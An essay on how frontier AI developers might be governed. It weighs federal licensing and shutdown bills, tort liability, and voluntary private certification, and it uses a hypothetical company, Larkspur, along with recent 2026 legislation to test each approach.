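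A statutory power to stop models might restrain the government as well as the companies. According to ARI, the Trump administration in effect limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models in June 2026 and requested a delay to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which amounted to licensing without published rules. The FRONTIER Act would be the only basis for federal officials to restrict a model for imminent catastrophic risk. Even a developer that dislikes shutdown orders may prefer one that has a deadline and involves a judge to an informal request that it can't easily refuse.

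*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, describes the SAFE AI Act. The act's sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, promise federal safety requirements, civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority", and would let states go further. The other two bills would displace some state law. For that reason, Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers the June draft harmful on balance, although he calls it the best federal framework proposed up to then.

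The FRONTIER Act may also change. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that, after the Hugging Face break-in, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing models. Trahan proposed revisions on November 19, so the duties described here come from the July version. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

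### What an audit would examine

All of these proposals depend on someone being able to tell whether a developer is careful. Brundage and colleagues give the most detailed account of how an auditor might do that. The coauthors include Weil, Ball and Ramakrishnan, who disagree about which regulatory tool should be the main one, though authorship didn't require endorsing every claim. Other coauthors work for organizations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain business if audits became compulsory.

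An auditor would test the developer's models and examine the company's security, its internal use of AI and how its managers make decisions about safety. Testing models would not be enough, because thieves might steal a model that has passed every test, or the company might use a dangerous model internally and never release it. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

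Suppose Larkspur says its filters block 99% of dangerous biology questions. An auditor with access only to the public product could try a few thousand questions and see whether the figure was plausible. With deeper access, the auditor could ask which version Larkspur had tested, interview the people who ran the tests, read the records of the decision to release, and check whether some employees use a version without filters.

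Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on information from the company and reach conclusions mostly about a particular system. At level 2 they see more confidential material, depend less on the company's word and assess the company as a whole. The paper recommends level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and only at level 4 could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company.

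So a legislature can make Larkspur hire an auditor, but no auditor can yet assure the state that Larkspur hasn't hidden a bad result. Employees who speak up could partly make up for this, so it is hard to understand why the FRONTIER Act dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections, a change that *Congress moves at tech pace* points out.

Audits also go out of date because developers constantly change their models. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding may become misleading within days or weeks, and they recommend periodic deep reviews, extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and automated monitoring in between. Illinois's yearly audit seems insufficient by this standard. The June draft comes closer because, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, CAISI could order additional audits after an incident or a substantial change to a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers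 could see the largest developers' unredacted records at any time.

Who pays the auditor also matters. If Larkspur chooses and pays its own, a firm known for harsh findings may lose business to a gentler one. Brundage and colleagues suggest compulsory disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and experiments with other ways of paying auditors. ARI's plan would eventually have the developer choose one verifier for each type of risk and the government assign another. The June draft would make auditors immune from claims for losses caused by models they had audited. That might persuade more firms to enter the market, but it would also remove one of their reasons to be careful. Brundage and colleagues would protect only auditors who followed established best practices, and they want to avoid a gap in liability.

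### Who would do the work?

Very few people outside the companies can do a deep audit of a frontier developer. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticizes OpenAI's blueprint for federal law on these grounds, because it reads as a list of obligations but its evaluations and audits depend on prerequisites that it doesn't state. ARI concedes that no healthy market of independent verifiers exists and that one may never emerge. S.B. 1047 would have faced this problem when its audit requirement took effect in January 2026. That month, Brundage and colleagues described level 1 as the peak of current practice and called for rapid growth in the number of auditors. Without enough competent auditors, compulsory audits could easily become what they call a "checkbox exercise".

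ARI would begin with government examiners, modeled on the Federal Reserve teams that supervise the largest banks. Private verifiers would join only in areas where a senior official had certified that there were enough capable ones, and the government would always do some of the examinations itself. Only officials would judge whether a developer's framework was adequate. ARI thinks the government can maintain the necessary expertise but probably couldn't keep up with the volume of examinations as developers and kinds of risk multiply.

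This is a reasonable start, but it mostly moves the shortage into the government. The June draft would let CAISI pay technical experts more than the usual civil service rates, and would authorize $100 million a year for the agency from 2027 to 2029, plus fees from developers and auditors. For comparison, ARI's framework covers only developers that each spend at least that much on training in a year. The FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadlines also look ambitious for an office that would still be recruiting.

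Advance notice of an audit requirement may help more. Few firms will train frontier auditors while audits are optional, but they have a reason to do so once a law guarantees them customers. Illinois allowed about 18 months between the governor's signature and the start of its audit requirement. That may not be enough for level 2 audits, but it is more realistic than S.B. 1047's schedule.

### Would approval protect the biggest companies?

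Much of the cost of meeting a safety standard doesn't depend on a company's size. If an audit and the preparation for it cost $10 million, Larkspur would spend 0.5% of its annual revenue, while a startup with $40 million in revenue would spend 25%. Standards may also reflect the practices of companies that already have large safety teams. ARI would draw partly on developers' published commitments when updating its standards, so a newcomer might have to match procedures that its rivals developed over years. A regulator that deals with the same five companies every week may also come to share their view of the industry.

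Supporters of the federal bills reply that small companies are exempt from the expensive duties. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Rep. Scott Franklin, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says the bill targets only the handful of companies with the most advanced models. ARI's spending threshold has the same purpose. The exemptions answer most of the objection for startups, but less of it for a challenger that takes on the full set of duties just as it grows large enough to compete with the leaders. California can't give the same reply if it applies its new baseline to all AI developers, as the governor's recommendations propose, unless it makes the baseline much lighter for small ones.

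The lobbying so far doesn't suggest that the leading companies want the strictest rules. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill to lawmakers, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judges the leaked text much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. If strict audits and shutdown orders mainly benefited incumbents, at least the most safety-minded of them would probably ask for more. But companies can misjudge their interests, and a rule they dislike may still keep out competitors. The risk of favoring incumbents seems greatest if officials must approve every release, since a company with a large legal staff and long experience of the regulator would have an advantage each time. Emergency orders carry less of this risk because most companies would never receive one.

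## The case for liability

Courts can hold frontier developers liable under tort law without a new agency, a supply of auditors or an act of Congress. Ramakrishnan considers negligence the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. Product liability and strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities might apply too, but courts have barely begun to decide when.

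### What a plaintiff has to prove

To win a negligence suit, a plaintiff must show that the developer owed her a duty of care, breached that duty, and injured her as a result. The duty is broad for bodily injury and property damage but narrow for financial loss and emotional distress. If a carelessly built AI sales agent defrauds a customer, for example, the customer probably has no negligence claim against anyone. A company that had to spend heavily on security because a model kept getting into its database would also recover nothing in tort if the model damaged no data. Ramakrishnan wants courts to close these gaps by requiring developers to take care that their models don't do things that would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person did them.

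Under product liability, a plaintiff must show that the model is a product, that it was defective, and that the defect injured her. A product can be defective because a safer design was reasonably available or because it lacked a warning. Courts in some states also consider whether the product was more dangerous than consumers would expect. The plaintiff doesn't always have to prove carelessness, though van der Merwe and colleagues describe this body of law as a mixture of strict and negligence-like rules that varies by state.

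No state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, a federal court in Florida allowed a product liability claim against a chatbot developer to proceed in *Garcia v. Character.AI*. The case later settled. Product liability also depends on a commercial sale or distribution, so, as Ramakrishnan points out, it would miss many harms from models that are stolen, used only internally, or given away.

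Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities would require the least proof from a plaintiff, if a judge agreed to apply it. She would only have to show that the activity caused her harm. In deciding whether to apply it, judges consider how large the risk is, whether reasonable care can reduce it, and how valuable and common the activity is. Her case is stronger while only a few companies train frontier models, and it will weaken as more companies build models with the same capabilities. Courts also rarely apply this rule to the seller of a dangerous object once a customer has it.

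### A terrorist with a model

Suppose a terrorist gets Larkspur's newest model to help make a chemical weapon and kills thirty people in a railway station. A victim's widow sues Larkspur for negligence.

Larkspur would first ask the judge to rule that it had no duty to protect strangers from its customers' crimes. Judges have ruled this way for other sellers. A car dealer, for instance, has no duty to check that a buyer has a valid license, and some courts have shielded gun manufacturers. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to differ about AI, as they have about guns.

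If the judge lets the case continue, a jury decides whether Larkspur took reasonable care. It would count against Larkspur if its rivals all blocked questions about chemical weapons and it didn't. But Larkspur could lose even if it did what everyone else did. *Catastrophic Liability* cites a 1932 case about a tugboat with no working radio. Many tugboats had none, but the court still found a breach of duty because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved.

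The widow must then prove causation. She has to show that the terrorist would have failed without the model, and Larkspur would argue that textbooks or a rival's model offered the same help. She also has to connect the deaths to what Larkspur did wrong. If Larkspur's fault was skipping a safety test, she must show that the test would have revealed the problem and led to a filter that would have stopped the terrorist.

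Weil thinks this second part could defeat many deserving claims because nobody can trace the cause through a model's inner workings. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement. In *Zuchowicz v. United States*, a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. The widow's lawyers would cite that case, though no court has yet applied it to a terrorist's use of a model.

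Larkspur's last argument is that the terrorist's crime breaks the chain of responsibility. It usually does if the crime was unforeseeable. But Larkspur has published a safety framework that names chemical weapons as a danger, so it would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the crime. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that such statements, together with experts' warnings, will lead many courts to hear these cases. They add that foreseeability is flexible, and that judges sometimes call a harm unforeseeable when they think liability would be unfair.

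Under strict liability, the widow would not have to prove a lack of reasonable care or show what the skipped test would have found. She would still have to prove that the harm would not have happened without the model.

### Weil's case for putting liability first

Weil favors strict liability because it makes a developer pay for the risk itself. A company that obeys a safety rule pays nothing for whatever danger remains. Under strict liability, the company has a reason to adopt any safeguard that costs less than the harm it would prevent, including safeguards that regulators don't know about.

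A tax on risk could in principle have the same effect, and economists often recommend taxes for pollution. A carbon tax works because officials can estimate the damage from one more ton of carbon dioxide. They have no such estimate for one more training run or a shorter safety test, so they wouldn't know what tax to charge. Imposing liability after harm occurs is more practical if, as Weil expects, the harm can be traced to a particular AI system.

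Liability also doesn't require regulators to know more than developers, or the public to agree about the danger. Some researchers think advanced AI may soon threaten human survival and others think this is overblown, so legislators writing a safety rule have to pick a side or compromise. Weil argues that liability adjusts by itself, since how much a developer pays depends on how dangerous its models turn out to be.

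Weil's argument about research seems to me the strongest of these.

Nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable models safe, so a regulator can't write down the right precautions. Rules are good at getting companies to adopt known methods, and Weil expects negligence law to do much the same, because courts take a narrow view of reasonable care. When a driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk or a smaller car would have done. In an AI case, they would probably ask whether the developer used established safety techniques, and only strict liability would give the developer a reason to invent better ones.

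By the time of a trial, a jury can also learn how a particular system failed, which a regulator couldn't have known when writing a rule. Weil relies on this in proposing punitive damages for small accidents that could have been catastrophes.

American courts don't currently apply the kind of liability that Weil recommends. Weil accepts that judges may change the law too slowly and wants legislatures to set the rules early, so that companies know what to expect. But that approach depends on legislators acting, as a safety statute does.

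Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design, is a narrower version. A victim would have to show that an AI system did something that would be a tort if a person did it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would then be liable, however careful it had been. The bill wouldn't help the widow, because the terrorist intended the attack.

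### What Weil thinks liability can't reach

*The limits of liability* (Weil 2024) lists several problems that liability handles poorly. Liability doesn't make companies share the cost of safety research that helps them all, so Weil would add prizes and subsidies. It also does little about misinformation or election interference, which rarely give any one person grounds to sue.

Some chains of cause and effect are too long to support a lawsuit. Suppose Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it and catch up, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a system that hurts someone. Meta would have contributed to the injury, but no court would hold it liable. Weil thinks this may justify regulating open-weight releases directly.

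Developers might also move to countries with weaker liability, and American victims would struggle to collect from a company with no assets in the United States. A treaty could require countries to enforce each other's court judgments, though Weil doubts that the United States and China would agree to one. Liability would also be much less effective if a government took over the leading developers, because governments are often immune from suit and officials care more about politics than damages. Finally, liability works poorly for disasters too large for any company to pay for, unless a smaller accident comes first.

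### Tort law as a gap-filler

Van der Merwe and colleagues agree with Weil about several advantages of liability. Courts can adapt to new technology case by case, and an industry may find it harder to capture many courts than one agency. Liability can also encourage companies to do more than the rules require. But they want liability only to fill the gaps in regulation, partly because a claim can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and most claims settle without creating any law. Judges and juries may also lack the expertise to assess a developer's precautions, and many of the experts who could help them have close ties to the industry.

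They also worry that the companies taking the most risk may be the ones that judge it worst. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models, and their estimates of the chance of a $10 billion accident range from 0.01% to 5%. The most worried developer expects to lose $500 million and holds back. The most confident expects to lose $1 million and releases its model, although its estimate may be the least accurate. This is a serious problem for Weil's claim that liability works despite disagreement, because each company responds to its own view of the risk. Weil's answer is compulsory insurance, which would mean that a more cautious insurer also assesses the risk.

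Ramakrishnan's 2026 article defends negligence against strict liability on different grounds. Suppose a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to rob a crypto wallet. If the developer had to pay for every such theft, it would have a reason to teach everyone less. Weil proposes subsidies to make up for lost benefits, but a general subsidy wouldn't solve this problem, because the developer would still lose money by answering a question that might lead to a lawsuit and gain nothing by helping the many people who asked it innocently. Under negligence, the developer pays only if answering was unreasonable.

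Ramakrishnan also rejects Weil's narrow account of negligence. Pennsylvania's highest court has held that a drug company can breach its duty by selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use, so a court could also find it negligent to release a dangerous model at all. A developer would probably hurt its case by telling a jury that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's behavior. It's less clear that courts would find the release itself negligent when several respected companies had released similar models.

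### Why a developer might prefer not to know

Ramakrishnan nevertheless thinks that liability, whether strict or based on negligence, has a serious flaw because it can discourage developers from finding out how dangerous their models are.

Suppose Larkspur suspects that a new model could help someone make a pathogen, and a $5 million study would settle the question. If the study finds nothing, Larkspur has some evidence that it was careful. If it finds a danger, Larkspur must delay the model, pay for better safeguards, or release it knowing about the problem. If someone later uses the model in an attack, the victims' lawyers can demand the study and use it to show that the model was capable of helping and that Larkspur knew, which could lead to punitive damages.

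If Larkspur never does the study, the victims have to show what the model could do, and they may have trouble finding independent experts. Larkspur's lawyers might therefore advise it to skip the study, keep it narrow, or stop when the early results look worrying. The risk of bad publicity gives any company similar reasons to avoid testing. But regulators can demand tests or information from makers of cars and chemicals, while AI developers face much weaker requirements.

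Liability can also encourage developers to study risks. A jury may decide that a careful developer would have done a study that the company skipped, and a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to learn how to prevent them. Early lawsuits show that testing can help either party. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, which concerns a teenager's suicide, the family alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. OpenAI answers that it tested the model thoroughly and that the model passed. Nobody has measured whether AI developers' incentive to study risks is stronger than their incentive not to, so Ramakrishnan's argument rests mainly on experience with toxic substances and other dangerous products.

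In 2024 van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung suggested strict liability, under which victims would no longer need to prove that the developer was careless, as one possible remedy for some risks. Ramakrishnan now thinks it would at most partly solve the problem, because evidence of what the developer knew could still increase the damages, and evidence of causation would become even more costly to the company.

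If Larkspur runs a model on its own servers, its logs may show that a hacker used it. If it publishes the weights instead, it has no such logs, and victims may never be able to prove which model the hacker used. Strict liability could therefore reward the riskier kind of release. Negligence has the same flaw, but a jury could at least find that publishing the weights was careless.

Legislatures could change these incentives. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest requiring developers to investigate and document risks, or telling courts to treat such work as evidence of care. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for a developer that harms someone after failing to look for the problem, disclose it, or hire independent investigators. Directors and officers might have to pay personally after a catastrophe.

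Ramakrishnan doubts that any of this would be enough and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate their risks and give outsiders the power to check. Earlier, in September 2024, Ramakrishnan had argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that direct regulation might be premature and that tort law was the better starting point, but dangerous capabilities have since begun to appear. A duty to test addresses the problem most directly, because Larkspur could no longer protect itself by remaining ignorant. California's S.B. 53 only partly imposes such a duty, since it lets developers decide what testing to promise.

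### Bills to expand or limit liability

The liability laws states have enacted are modest. California's A.B. 316 stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI acted autonomously, but plaintiffs must still prove the rest of their case. Another California law, S.B. 243, lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots.

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a more ambitious proposal, the AI LEAD Act, in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025). That would settle whether AI systems are products, a question state courts have left open. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that plaintiffs could sue developers for defective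 design, failure to warn or breach of an express warranty, or under strict liability. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* defines a developer to include a company that builds AI for its own commercial use, so the act might cover some internal uses that ordinary product liability would miss.

More proposals followed the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley's support for new AI rules conflicts with the position of the White House and much of the Republican Party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Rep. Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties, the people Weil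 most wants to protect, to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

Senate negotiators have also discussed a federal duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Despite its name, this is closer to regulation than to tort law, because an official could act before anyone was hurt. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also override state AI laws. Most tort law is state law, so the wording of that provision could decide whether victims keep their existing claims. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would impose a duty of care while allowing some general state laws, according to Barnes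 & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

Other legislators want less liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would shield AI developers from many civil suits if they met disclosure requirements, NBC News reports. The bill focuses on AI that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use in their work.

In early 2025, the European Union abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused what an AI system did. That would have eased one of the hardest parts of a victim's case. Victims who need to prove fault must still rely on the law of each member state. However, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, does treat software as a product.

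## The case for voluntary standards and private certification

Courts can take years to decide what reasonable care requires, and legislatures may need years to correct a statute that defines it. Supporters of voluntary standards want rules written by people who can change them faster. Ball points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers already update their models almost every week.

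The companies also have much of the expertise. Suppose testers at Larkspur find that users can get around its biology filters by spreading a question over several conversations. Larkspur can change its tests that week, and its rivals can copy the change as soon as they hear of it. A legislature would have to learn about the trick, hold hearings and pass an amendment, and by then users might have found another trick.

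Supporters add that nobody yet knows what a good standard would require. Anthropic argued in 2024 that the law would probably require third-party testing eventually, but that finding a workable system meant trying one first. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted compulsory tests and a power to block models that fail them, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). This uncertainty is therefore a good reason to start with voluntary standards, but a weaker reason to keep them once companies have learned what works.

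### Company promises, formal standards and federal tests

Anthropic and OpenAI published early safety frameworks in 2023, and the Seoul commitments of May 2024 turned the practice into an industry norm. Each company that signed promised to choose and state a level of risk it would find intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below that level.

Formal standards bodies work more slowly. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published a general AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2023. It covers how an organization should manage its AI work and doesn't set a safety level for frontier models. In a letter that the committee quotes, the California Chamber of Commerce praises standards bodies for bringing together thousands of experts "over many years". This supports the case for their expertise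 but weakens the argument about speed, because a standard that takes many years to write has little speed advantage over a statute.

CAISI provides some outside checks within the voluntary system. It tests models for national security risks, mainly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The testing began under the Biden administration. OpenAI and Anthropic have taken part since 2024, and other leading developers joined later. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the government can get what it needs through voluntary testing. It fears that officials with coercive power would hold models hostage for political concessions.

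### The White House review of June 2026

President Trump created another voluntary review on June 2, 2026, with the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Suppose Larkspur has built a model that is unusually good at hacking. Larkspur can ask whether the model is a "covered frontier model", which the director of the National Security Agency decides with the help of classified tests. If it is, Larkspur can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom Larkspur and the government would choose together. The original proposal was for 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order states that it does not authorize compulsory licensing.

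The threshold depends only on cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking might fall outside the review, though CAISI could still test it if Larkspur agreed.

Officials finished the detailed framework in early August and showed it to the companies but not to the public. Gao (2026) reports in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai, that the framework excludes open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who could read it. The administration also declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

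Secrecy removes much of the value of a voluntary standard. Officials have a good reason to hide the test questions, since developers could train models to do badly on them. But if the rest of the framework is secret too, a company that wasn't part of the discussions can't adopt it, a court can't use it to judge reasonable care, and independent researchers can't point out its mistakes.

The government's actions soon made the word "voluntary" doubtful. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and did not get approval for a broad launch until July. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the left-leaning Center for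 American Progress concludes, as ARI does, that these steps amount to licensing. The Center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but worries that an administration with unpublished rules could reward friends, for example by giving one political party early access to a model before an election.

People who are usually warier of regulation reached a similar conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the order as a disguised system of involuntary preapproval. Just Security, a law and policy site, says the administration could not lawfully have required preclearance without existing statutory authority or a new act of Congress. Even if that is true, a company that has just seen a rival lose public access to its best model will probably treat the next request as an instruction.

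The White House has since negotiated a wider accord with the industry. On December 3 the two sides set deadlines for four of its goals, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the accord as nonbinding. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 and have January deadlines for control standards and board reviews.

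The accord is good evidence that voluntary arrangements can move quickly. Its deadline was four weeks away, while Illinois gave developers about 18 months to prepare for audits. But with so few capable auditors, a company could meet the accord's deadline by signing a contract for a shallow audit.

### Ball's certification plan

Ball wants to give companies a stronger reason to accept outside standards. A legislature would first create a commission, with members such as the director of the federal standards agency and appointees from outside government. The commission would license private certifiers that were technically and legally credible and independent of the industry. It could investigate certifiers and revoke their licenses, but would have no broad power to make rules.

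Each certifier would publish its own safety and security standards. Larkspur could apply to any certifier, or to none. If it met a certifier's standards, the certifier would issue it a certificate and audit it every year. Ball thinks oversight should cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally, because individual models change too fast to be a stable target.

In return, Larkspur would gain a safe harbor for harm that other people cause by misusing its models. If Larkspur had a certificate, the widow in the chemical weapon example would lose her negligence suit unless she could show that the company had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, meaning far more careless than in an ordinary lapse. But if the model had escaped from Larkspur's own computers and injured someone, the victim could still sue, because no customer had misused it. The safe harbor would not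 affect consumer protection or civil rights law.

The certifier could withdraw Larkspur's protection if the company stopped complying. The commission would audit the certifiers and could revoke the license of any that ignored violations.

Ball would give up these lawsuits on the grounds that AI will be a platform that other activity depends on, like electricity or the telephone network. Someone who loses money to a telephone swindler can't sue the phone company. Ball also imagines a world of apes in which somebody finds a spring whose water gives human intelligence to anyone who drinks it. If the spring's owner had to pay for every foreseeable misuse of intelligence, the owner would be liable for nearly everything anyone did and would stop selling the water.

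This seems right about ordinary fraud but is less convincing for a chemical weapon, because a developer can foresee that danger and try to block a narrow set of questions, which a phone company can't do. Ball also acknowledges that many industries with this kind of protection are among the country's most heavily regulated. Larkspur could get the protection by meeting a standard that a private body wrote.

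Ball also has practical complaints about tort law. The first serious rules for frontier AI might come from whichever case happened to reach trial. Plaintiffs tend to sue the richest company in a chain of suppliers, whether or not it was most at fault. Only about half of what defendants pay reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal program that compensates people injured by vaccines.

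The vaccine program limits lawsuits but compensates victims from a fund. Ball proposes no such fund, so the widow would lose her claim against Larkspur and get nothing in its place.

Ball offers weaker versions of the safe harbor. It could cover only incidents below a set limit, such as $500 million in damage or some number of deaths. Above that limit, the protection could disappear, or courts could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. A low enough limit on deaths would let the widow keep her suit. Ball expects some companies would not bother to join if the law offered only a presumption.

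Companies would be free to stay out, since Ball presents the plan as a competitor to existing law and wants them to choose whichever they prefer. But a company that badly underestimates its risks will see little value in protection from lawsuits, so the developers that most need an outside check may not join.

### Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets

Ball takes much of the idea from *Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance* (2023) by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their scheme, the government decides what results it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. The regulators compete for developers as customers. Every developer must have a regulator, which Ball's plan doesn't require, but it can choose which one and switch to another.

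Competition among private certifiers is supposed to make regulation cheaper and more inventive. One certifier might use AI to write new safety tests automatically, and another might monitor a developer's systems continuously instead of inspecting them once a year. Ball imagines certifiers that specialize in open-weight models, or in startups that sell AI agents, so that small companies don't have to follow rules written for large ones. Certifiers could also work across state lines, so companies wouldn't need a different audit in each state.

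Setting target results is attractive for a legislature that doesn't understand the technology. If officials want fewer stolen bank logins, they can count the thefts linked to each regulator's customers and drop the regulators that do badly.

Because catastrophes are rare, counting them is a poor way to compare private regulators. Suppose the developers under one regulator have a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster each year, and those under another have a 1% chance. The chance of no disaster in ten years is about 99% for the first group and 90% for the second, so officials would most likely see no disasters under either regulator. To tell the regulators apart, they would have to study near misses or inspect the regulators' methods, which would require much of the expertise the government had hoped to find in the market.

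Ball does not ask the government to set such targets at the start, though lawmakers could add them once they had data on incidents. Until then, the commission would mainly judge whether a certifier was competent. This approach is more realistic, but it lets private bodies decide the level of safety.

### What California enacted

California's S.B. 813 began as an attempt to put these ideas into law. Its sponsor was Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow when the private governance paper appeared. Early versions from 2025 would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries.

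By July 2026 the bill would have created a seven-member commission to write two tiers of standards, one for complying with state law and one for companies that wanted to show they did substantially more. The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about every use of AI. TechNet, a trade group, warned of a patchwork of state schemes, since Ohio and Connecticut were pursuing their own.

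Newsom signed a much narrower law in September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) has no commission and neither tier of standards. Instead, the state's Government Operations Agency will decide which auditors qualify as "independent verification organizations", based on their technical skill and their independence from the companies they assess. The law gives the agency until January 1, 2028, but an order by Newsom has made the criteria due on May 1, 2027, according to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. Developers do not have to hire any of these organizations.

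The enacted law also drops the protection from lawsuits. An audit that follows the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a suit over harm from AI.

Under Ball's full safe harbor, a judge would probably dismiss the widow's case before trial. Under a presumption of reasonable care, she would need evidence strong enough to overcome it, although she has to prove carelessness in any negligence suit. Under S.B. 813, the jury can hear that Larkspur passed an audit and give that whatever weight it likes. Even without the bill, Larkspur's lawyers would probably have tried to tell the jury about the audit.

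California has kept the certifiers but dropped most of the reward for using them. A company might still want an audit to reassure business customers, or to prepare for a state that requires one. Ball thinks reputation may matter more to developers than a fine, because banks and hospitals will want proof that a model is safe before they give it important work. If so, developers could seek certification under S.B. 813 even without a safe harbor, and victims would keep their claims. If few developers seek it, that will suggest Ball was right that they needed legal protection.

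The companion law, A.B. 1405, regulates the auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that the state must open a public registry by January 1, 2029, and that from then on nobody may sell or carry out a covered AI audit without registering. Auditors may not seek a job with a client during an audit, or audit a company if they have an interest that could impair their judgment. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry. An earlier draft would have made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before taking a job with the client. The official summary of the final law does not mention a waiting period, so an auditor may be able to write a lenient report and go to work for the client soon afterward.

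### Will certifiers compete by being lenient?

Certifiers would have the same reason as auditors to go easy on the developers that choose and pay them. Credit rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, because the banks whose mortgage securities they rated paid them and could switch to another agency. S.B. 813 forbids verification organizations to accept payment that depends on the result of an assessment, but that ban alone would not stop developers from choosing lenient certifiers.

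Ball's main safeguard against lenient certifiers is to let the commission revoke a certifier's license if one of its customers causes a major harm because the certifier was careless. Every company it certified would then lose its protection, so Larkspur would have a reason to avoid a certifier with a bad reputation even if it was careful itself.

Whether this works depends on how likely revocation is. Suppose the easy certifier saves Larkspur $20 million a year in tests and delays, and losing the safe harbor would cost it $500 million. If Larkspur puts the chance of revocation by the commission at 1% a year, its expected annual loss is $5 million and the easy certifier is still the better deal. Larkspur would prefer a stricter certifier only if that chance exceeded 4%.

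Officials might also hesitate to revoke a certifier's license. There are only a few frontier developers, so one certifier could easily cover most of them, and revoking its license would expose much of the industry to lawsuits at once. Ball calls revocation "a blunt instrument" and expects the commission to save it for serious misconduct. The proposal also doesn't settle whether developers would lose protection for harm that had already happened. If they wouldn't, the company that caused the disaster could remain protected from lawsuits over it unless its own conduct was grossly negligent.

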